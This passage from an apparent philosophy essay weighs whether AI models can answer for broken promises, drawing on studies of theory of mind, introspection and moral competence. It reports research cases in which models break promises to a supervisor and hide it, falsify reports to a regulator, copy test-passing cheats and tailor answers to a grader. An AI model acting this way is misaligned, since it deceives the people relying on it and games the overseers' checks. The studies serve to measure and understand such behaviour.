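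Ackerman then gave seven of the more capable models a version of the game that replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. The models were GPT-5.2-chat, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1. Their average scores without written reasoning were:

| Task | With the story | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% |
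| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Teammate's true or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

These models' results with the list show that they understood the rules and could usually choose well once they knew who knew what. Six of the seven scored 100% on their own knowledge when given the list, while DeepSeek V3.1 did worse than before. But the list also gave a strong hint by reminding the player that things can happen while someone is out of the room. Seven weaker models gained little from the list.

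### One rule for a teammate and another for oneself

The score of 89.3% is weak evidence that a model tracks what B believes, because a model could get every question in that task right by telling B the answer whenever B had left the room. The same rule would score only 50% on the task about true and false beliefs, where B has always left the room but sometimes still has the right answer. Six of the seven models scored between 53% and 63% on that task, close to what the rule would produce. Only GPT-5.2-chat, at 98%, clearly distinguished a teammate who was wrong from one who had left the room but still had the right answer.

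When Ackerman asked the models what B believed instead of having them choose an action, six of them correctly identified B's false belief 99.7% of the time. They had literal theory of mind, but most didn't use it to decide whether B needed help.

The models could have solved the task about their own knowledge with an equally simple rule, which was to ask B after leaving the room. In one example, C puts an apple in the box, and the player leaves while the others stay. GPT-5 without written reasoning chose to pass instead of asking B, as if the apple must still be there. Five of the seven models scored exactly 50% on this task, the same score a player would get by always passing. When B left the room, these models acted as if B's information might be out of date, but they didn't treat their own information this way after leaving.

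Passing may have been a reasonable bet. If the player asks B and then answers correctly, the team gains half a point, which is one point minus a half-point deduction. If the player passes, the expected gain is the probability that the apple is still in the box. Passing is therefore better if the player thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the apple is there.

Another of Ackerman's checks weakens this objection. Six of the models were asked whether they knew *for certain* what the container held, and whether B did. They were right 61.5% of the time about themselves and 95.0% of the time about B. Betting can't explain that difference, because a player who thinks the apple is probably still there should say they aren't certain. The weaker models did better on the question about themselves, averaging 73.8%, even though they failed in the game.

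Ackerman concludes that the models had trouble seeing themselves as players bound by the same rules as everyone else. Seeing oneself this way is close to what step (3) requires, and to what Mead thought children learn from organised games. The models' difficulty also resembles the failure of self-location that Ward describes, in which a system knows a fact about systems of its kind without realising that it is one of them. The man on the train can say "I hadn't seen you" only because he accepts that there might be something he hasn't seen. Otherwise, he would think the woman was complaining about nothing.

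Children find this hard too. Ackerman cites research in which children showed a comparable understanding of their own ignorance only after age five, later than most pass the Sally-Anne task.

### What written reasoning adds

When they reasoned in writing, the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks and did as well as people at tracking what they themselves knew. They typically restated the story and worked out what each player knew, in effect producing the list that Ackerman had supplied. In the example with the apple, GPT-5 asked B after noting that the others could have moved things around.

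A language model's need to write out its reasoning is no reason to dismiss its ability to track what it and others know. Temple Grandin also worked out other people's states of mind slowly and explicitly, and she could still understand them. But because of this need, the same model may recognise its own ignorance when it has time to reason and miss it when it has to answer immediately.

Reasoning didn't always help. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that the story mentioned no changes after the player left, so there had been none. It overlooked the rule that the player doesn't hear about events inside the room while outside it. In effect, it confused what the player could know with what a narrator would know. Models that referred to the player as "you" while reasoning tended to do worse than those that wrote "I", although some that wrote "I" very frequently just repeated that they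 knew the answer. This is a correlation, so making a model write "I" might not improve its answers.

Two further findings suggest that some models were keeping track of what others knew. Ackerman searched several large public collections of training text for distinctive phrases from the game and found few or none, so the models probably hadn't memorised it. Models that did well on the teammate tasks also scored lower when the story contained more changes in who knew what. Adding irrelevant events made little difference when models answered without written reasoning. But the extra changes in who knew what didn't affect reasoning models' scores on the task about their own knowledge, so they may have solved it by another method.

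Models that could reason in writing also lied more often, and the most advanced did so strategically. Lying meant giving up half a point, so a player who understands beliefs will lie only to an opponent whose belief is correct. In one case, C had seen an apple go into the bag and would have to say what was in it. GPT-5-chat worked out that C would answer correctly, and gave up half a point to tell C that the bag held a brick. Since the rules allowed lying, this was more like bluffing at cards than deceiving a user. The newest models in the study, Anthropic's 4.6 series, OpenAI's 5.4 series and Google's 3.1 series, lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that their developers had trained them to have a more honest character. If so, the drop doesn't mean that they understood their opponents less well.

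### Whether models can detect their own states

A player can infer from where it was that it may have missed something, without examining its own mind. Other experiments test whether models have any access to their own internal states. A model's statements about itself are poor evidence of such access, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided such reports by adapting tests in which an animal can show uncertainty by declining a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. If it can estimate its chance of being right, it should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Many of the models, which ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did this to some extent, and newer ones did it more. After allowing for visible signs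 of difficulty, such as topic and length, the strongest correlation between a model's choices and its ability was only 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Some models rarely passed even when their teammate had got everything right, so their low scores may partly reflect a tendency to answer rather than pass.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would say. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its old answer, and is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong. To give a different answer, it has to work out what it said last time. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman compared this with a version in which the old answer had only been lost. Recent models, especially OpenAI's, had some success, but the effect was modest.

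In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) changed models' internal states and asked the models whether they noticed. Lindsey counts a model's report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and doesn't come from reading the model's own output. The model must also represent the state as its own. A model that researchers have pushed towards the word "love" might say "I am thinking about love" just because that word is now the most likely output, without having noticed any change in its own state.

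In the main experiment, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for text in capital letters, subtracted those for ordinary text, and added the difference back into the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said that it did, before it had written anything that could have revealed the thought, and linked the thought to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named injected concepts about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent the other details they give. The experiment provides only indirect evidence that the models represented the thoughts as their own.

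The ability may be greater than this suggests. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept, even though its internal activations contained clear signs of the injection. After they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. The training may have brought out an existing ability or taught the model a new one. Other researchers are testing a simpler explanation, that the injection makes the text seem unusual to the model and the model reports only that something is odd.

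Lindsey's most relevant experiment for answering claims tested whether a model treats an output as its own. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have checked what it had been representing before the word appeared, not just whether the word fitted. Carruthers's patient, who said he was going to get a Coke, seems to have had only his own behaviour as evidence. So a model's statement that it didn't mean something may sometimes have a basis in its earlier states, although Lindsey could reverse the statement by altering those states.

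## Whether predicting others is enough for moral participation

Suppose a future model has none of the weaknesses that Ackerman and Lindsey found. It keeps track of what everyone knows, notices when its own information is out of date, and reports its intentions accurately. Ruth, whose neighbour left her waiting on the day of her eye operation, uses an assistant built on this model to arrange a taxi for the new date. The assistant promises to book one and doesn't. It can predict how long she will sit waiting in the hall, what she will think of it and which words will calm her down, and it sends her a well-worded apology.

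This assistant has theory of mind and a self-model, but philosophers have suggested several things it might still lack. It may not care about Ruth, may feel nothing, or may be unable to commit itself to anything. Or it may need other people to accept it as someone who can apologise.

### Caring about the person who complains

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh raised the worry about caring in 2010. He argued that if morality depends on emotions and robots have none, engineers could at most program robots to follow rules, and such robots would resemble psychopaths and be dangerous. The assistant could use what it knows about Ruth to help her or to exploit her. Similarly, Winfield's robot could turn its predictions against people, and some models lied strategically in Ackerman's game. If the assistant has learned that most customers stop complaining after a warm apology and a £5 voucher, it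 may send Ruth both and still not book the next taxi.

The comparison with psychopaths is misleading in one respect, because a psychopath who exploits people usually wants something for himself, such as money or excitement, and a machine might not. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) argues that an agent without feelings could still want other people to do well. It might even have more of these desires than selfish ones, since getting what it wanted for itself would bring it no pleasure.

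On this view, concern depends on what a system aims at. An assistant that aimed to get Ruth to hospital would check the booking the night before, even if she would never find out. An assistant that aimed only to avoid complaints would skip the check if giving her a voucher cost less. The two would usually behave alike, differing only when helping her and preventing her complaints required different actions.

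Coeckelbergh suggested that engineers might instead build "quasi-moral" robots, which learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He thinks this is less troubling than it sounds, because people also rely on appearances with one another. But people check appearances against later conduct, and Ruth would stop believing Tom's apologetic look if he let her down again. Looking sorry is also good evidence of remorse only if people seldom look sorry when they aren't. If engineers train a robot to look sorry whenever this calms people down, Ruth can't treat its expression as evidence of remorse.

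### Whether an agent must be able to feel

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms can't be accountable because they feel nothing. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a human being that has no experiences. Véliz considers algorithms a functional version of such a creature. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is.
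2. A being that feels nothing can't value anything. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers to rank them.
3. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms lack the understanding and the motives that accountability requires.

Véliz thinks a person who has some sense of what pleasure and pain are can sympathise with others without having felt every kind of pain they have.

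Semler replies by taking the abilities that moral agency seems to require and arguing that none of them needs consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the agent:

- **Acting on beliefs and desires.** Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without any accompanying feeling.
- **Having moral concepts.** A person who has never touched sandpaper can know what it is. An agent that had never felt pain could similarly know that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing pain is bad.
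- **Responding to moral reasons.** An agent might notice that the short way home would injure a bystander, count this against taking it, and choose the longer way.
- **Understanding morality.** This includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and applying it to a similar case.

Semler then imagines a zombie that has injured someone. It knows that what it did was wrong, can explain why, and offers the victim compensation. Semler doubts that its lack of feeling should stop anyone from holding it responsible.

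The argument has two weak points. First, the people who Semler observes can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, without being able to imagine what it feels, have all felt some pain themselves. That is all Véliz asks, and Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. Second, the zombie uses moral concepts correctly by definition, since it works exactly like a human being. The example may show that the idea of an unfeeling moral agent is coherent, but not that engineers could build one. Semler claims to have at least shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary.

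How much feeling the assistant would need also depends on Ruth's complaint. If she says that it broke its word and made her miss her operation, it has to understand that she relied on it, that her eyesight matters to her, and that she had no other way to get there. It is hard to see why understanding this would require having suffered. If she says "You have no idea what it was like to sit there again", she is right, and the assistant would be lying if it claimed to know.

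Consciousness may matter more for how the assistant responds. On theories of moral address, people who blame someone want that person to feel guilt. Semler accepts that the argument won't persuade those who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, as Strawson and Shoemaker do. A defender of Semler could say that Ruth is owed an acknowledgement, some compensation and better conduct in future, and that guilt only matters because it usually moves humans to provide them. Many people would find this unsatisfying. Someone who discovers that a friend's tearful apology was an act feels wronged again, even if the friend paid for everything. But the hurt comes partly from the pretence, and the assistant could admit its fault without pretending to feel bad.

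Semler points out a further oddity, which is that if only conscious beings are moral patients, an unfeeling agent could have obligations to others while nobody had obligations to it. Such an agent would have only part of a member's role in a moral community, because it could answer Ruth's complaint and complain to the taxi firm on her behalf but could never have grounds for a complaint of its own.

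### Making a promise one's own

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be responsible because they can't commit themselves to anything. On this account, being committed to an action requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. An agent has intrinsic intentionality if its thoughts are about something for the agent itself and not only for people who interpret it. Users can learn the temperature from a thermometer that reads 22°C, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Self-attributed action means that the agent regards what it does as its own, so that it can justify or repudiate it.

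Keshet thinks language models have neither. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different replies. In one run the assistant tells Ruth "I promise to book your taxi", and in another it might have told her that it couldn't book taxis. Keshet argues that this variation isn't choice, because an action is free when the agent is its author, and being unpredictable isn't enough to make it free.

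That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether models can make commitments. Developers can turn off the random selection so that the model always uses the most probable token, and nobody would think this made its promises any more or less genuine. Describing the mechanism doesn't settle the question either, since Keshet allows that physical processes might produce intrinsic intentionality.

Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. It describes models that learn to predict human text and never learn from text they have generated. Many current models then go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automated program, scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Such a model learns from the results of its actions, though this doesn't mean it regards them as its own.

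Keshet finds no evidence that models attribute actions to themselves. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" provides a little evidence that they do, though the ability it revealed is unreliable.

Keshet's argument about consistency is more persuasive. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and then, in a different context, justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but others can confront them with what they said. If Ruth starts a new conversation and the assistant has no record of the old one, it can't connect her complaint with anything it did. The company could fix this by storing the earlier conversation, but the assistant would still have to treat its promise as a reason to book the taxi, not just as a fact about a customer's history.

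### Standing behind one's words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita to address the problem. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam enters the details into an app that has learned from ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night.

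Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a mechanic decide how to fix his car. Brian and Charles are being sensible, while Adam is being shallow. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but Adam's decision is his own. If he later feels remorse, it will be for what he decided, not for what the app worked out.

This shows that Adam can't hand over his responsibility, but the same would be true if he had asked a priest. The case against machines in particular rests on Sparrow's account of moral authority. Two people can give the same advice in the same words, and a listener may rightly take only one of them seriously, because her life shows that she understands what she is talking about. Sparrow notes that a sentiment can be profound coming from a moral exemplar and banal on a tea towel. A machine has not lived a life that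 could give its words this weight. It also lacks the face and voice by which people tell wisdom from glibness, so its advice can be worth no more than a book's.

Ruth, however, isn't asking for advice. A nineteen-year-old who has never faced a hard decision may have nothing useful to say about Adam's father, but he still owes Ruth an apology if he forgets to pick her up. Neither making a complaint nor answering one takes the kind of authority Sparrow describes. The woman on the train can demand that the man move off her foot just because it is hers.

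Sparrow's remarks about remorse are more relevant. To credit a machine with remorse, people would have to make sense of the idea that guilt had blighted its life or forgiveness had transformed it. Sparrow struggles to imagine this of any machine. Ruth's assistant may deal with thousands of other customers that day, and its failure need not affect anything that matters to it. Remorse in a machine would be a less strange idea if the machine had lasting projects, and relationships it could lose by treating people badly.

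Sparrow adds that nothing a machine produced could remove doubt about whether it really felt remorse, whereas people see one another's feelings in their faces and bodies. This seems too strict, because people accept written apologies from strangers. Sparrow could answer that the recipients assume a human being wrote the apology.

Sparrow thinks that until machines have such lives, their designers or users must answer for what the machines do. Keshet also assigns responsibility to the people and institutions involved. For Ruth's purposes they are right, since the company has the money to compensate her and could have tested its booking system. But a person or company can be responsible for what another agent does, as parents sometimes are for their children, so the company's responsibility doesn't show that the assistant has none.

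### Whether recognition could make a machine a member

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, argue that a robot's moral standing depends on its relationships with people and its role in society. Véliz, Semler, Keshet and Sparrow all assume that we should first find out what a machine is like and then decide how to treat it, an order that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh consider backwards. The usual reasoning is that a property such as sentience is sufficient for moral status, a certain being has that property, and so that being has moral status. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh object that nobody can be sure which property qualifies a being or whether a given being has it. In practice, they argue, people first respond to another being as someone or something, and afterwards find properties to justify their response.

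They write about what we owe to robots, animals and ecosystems, not what a robot could owe us. But someone might extend the idea to a family that scolds its household robot, expects apologies from it and forgives it, much as parents talk to a baby as if it could already reason. If this treatment were enough to make the robot a member of the moral community, what went on inside it wouldn't matter.

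Critics such as Henrik Sætra reply that people relate to a being as they do because of its properties, so the relational view is a disguised version of the approach it rejects. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that properties still matter, but only as they appear to people within a relationship. They also reject the charge that their view makes moral status arbitrary, arguing that once a community has established a status, it is a social fact that individuals can't change as they please.

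These replies are more convincing about what people owe to robots than about whether a robot could answer for itself. A community can give a robot a social status, but that doesn't by itself enable the robot to explain its actions. Treating a robot like a baby might help it learn to do so, depending on how it learns.

A being can also belong to the moral community without others recognizing it as a member. Slaveholders refused to listen to the complaints of the people they had enslaved, who were able to make and answer claims. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want their approach to expose the power behind such exclusions. But to say that the slaveholders were mistaken, and not just powerful, one has to point to something about the enslaved people that the slaveholders ignored.

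Recognition affects whether an apology achieves anything. The woman on the train nodded, and that settled the matter between her and the man. If Ruth thinks of the assistant as a broken vending machine, its apology can't restore her trust. Before she forgives it, she might reasonably want to know whether it keeps its promises because people rely on them or because it is rewarded for doing so.

### A promise and a grader

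In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) present a way to test for reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

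The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then had each copy promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and gave it a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

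They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model had given the supervisor its word in every case, so the supervisor's claim was always the same. Whether the model kept its word depended, especially late in training, on which behaviour it thought would score well. In one transcript, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure. It made the promise anyway, used the tool, and didn't tell the supervisor. In a second task, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.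 There too, beliefs about the grader affected the late version much more than the early one.

The late version behaved like a neighbour who drives Ruth to hospital only when the rest of the street is watching. Anyone who saw only the right-hand column would think it was more trustworthy than the early version, because it broke its promise less often there. Adam Smith thought people want to deserve approval as well as receive it, and these results suggest that the late version was mostly trying to get approval.

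A model could have a better reason to follow the grader if the grader's preferences show what the developers want. To rule this out, the researchers told the model that the developers wanted the opposite. They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and even European law. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties. Training seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

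These results come from research versions of one model, without the safety training that developers normally add, and the increase was weaker in some of the coding tasks. They show that reinforcement learning can lead a model to prioritize approval over the person it made a promise to, though not that it always does. Better theory of mind wouldn't solve the problem, because the late version could already keep track of what the supervisor, the leaders and the grader each wanted, and it used this knowledge to decide whom to please.

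### Cheats, verdicts and warnings

The grader in that experiment was an imagined judge of the model's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how AI agents respond to real verdicts on their teammates. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They were instructed not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

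Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who each saw one of these cheats then cheated too.

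Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance as permission, or may simply learn from the record how to pass the test. One comparison supports the first explanation. Of 68 agents who worked alone and had seen no cheat, 30 cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents in teams who had an empty record and had not read that sentence, only 4 cheated. The agents who copied a rejected cheat are better evidence that the record taught them a method.

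An agent could copy a cheat that was accepted and still care what the people who made the rule want. A new employee who sees her manager repeatedly approve padded expense claims may conclude that nobody minds, but she has no such excuse if the manager sends the claims back. Copying a rejected cheat does not seem to be a simple desire for approval either, since the agent has just seen the cheat fail to win any. The agents that copied rejected cheats seem to have cared most about passing the test.

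A rejection label also isn't much like a complaint, because it concerns somebody else's work and doesn't explain what was wrong with it. Warnings from honest teammates come closer to moral address, because they named the faulty test and the rule. When the record carried no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference, so the agents weren't just doing whatever a teammate suggested. But an automated check's verdict influenced them more than a teammate's reason. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

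Nobody in these experiments confronted an agent about its own cheating or asked it to put things right, so the results show what influences agents before they act but don't show how well they answer for what they have done.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Counting cheats can't show whether it recognised that people would rely on the code or whether its training made it follow rules of this kind regardless of the reason for them.

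### Telling right answers from right reasons

A 2026 paper in *Nature* proposes ways to draw this distinction. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities wrote it as a roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models. A model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate answers, and has moral competence if it does so because of morally relevant considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) similarly describes competence as the ability to identify, understand and respond to moral reasons.

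The roadmap's main idea is to change the details of a case and see which changes affect the model's answer. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret. A competent model's answer should depend on the party, but not on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. For Ruth's assistant, researchers could change relevant details, such as whether it had promised her a taxi and whether she had another way to get to hospital, and irrelevant ones, such as her name and the colour of her front door.

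Such tests need unfamiliar dilemmas, because models have probably read most of the well-known ones along with what philosophers wrote about them. The paper's example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Models can also give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they write a short reply or choose from a list. Because people disagree about which considerations matter, May and his colleagues suggest that different cultures may need different tests.

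May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, and other research supports caution about high scores. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations pay too much attention to whether a model reaches the right verdict and too little to how well it reasons. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models generally did better than non-expert people on standard moral scenarios, which tend to contain only the relevant facts. When they mixed those facts with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Ruth's message to the assistant would be more like the second case, since she might mention the operation halfway through a paragraph about her cat.

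A model may also work out what a test is for. Højmark and colleagues found that when a prompt stated what the grader and the users each preferred, some models recognised the conflict as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. It gave the answer a loyal assistant would give, but its reason was still to please the grader. This is partly why the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of putting the information in the prompt. Tests of moral competence would likewise have to vary what a model believes about who is judging it, as well as the details of the case.

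Even a model that passed might resemble Darwall's man, who never treads on anyone's foot but thinks he answers to nobody. Researchers could test whether a system regards a promise as something it owes to a particular person by using that person's power to release it. Suppose an assistant has promised to book Ruth a taxi. If Ruth writes that her sister will drive her, the assistant no longer owes her the taxi, but it still owes her one if the company merely stops counting taxi bookings when it scores the assistant's work. A system that cancelled the taxi in the first case and booked it in the second would be treating the promise as Ruth's to waive. The late version of o3 would probably have failed the second part, since whether it kept its word depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted.
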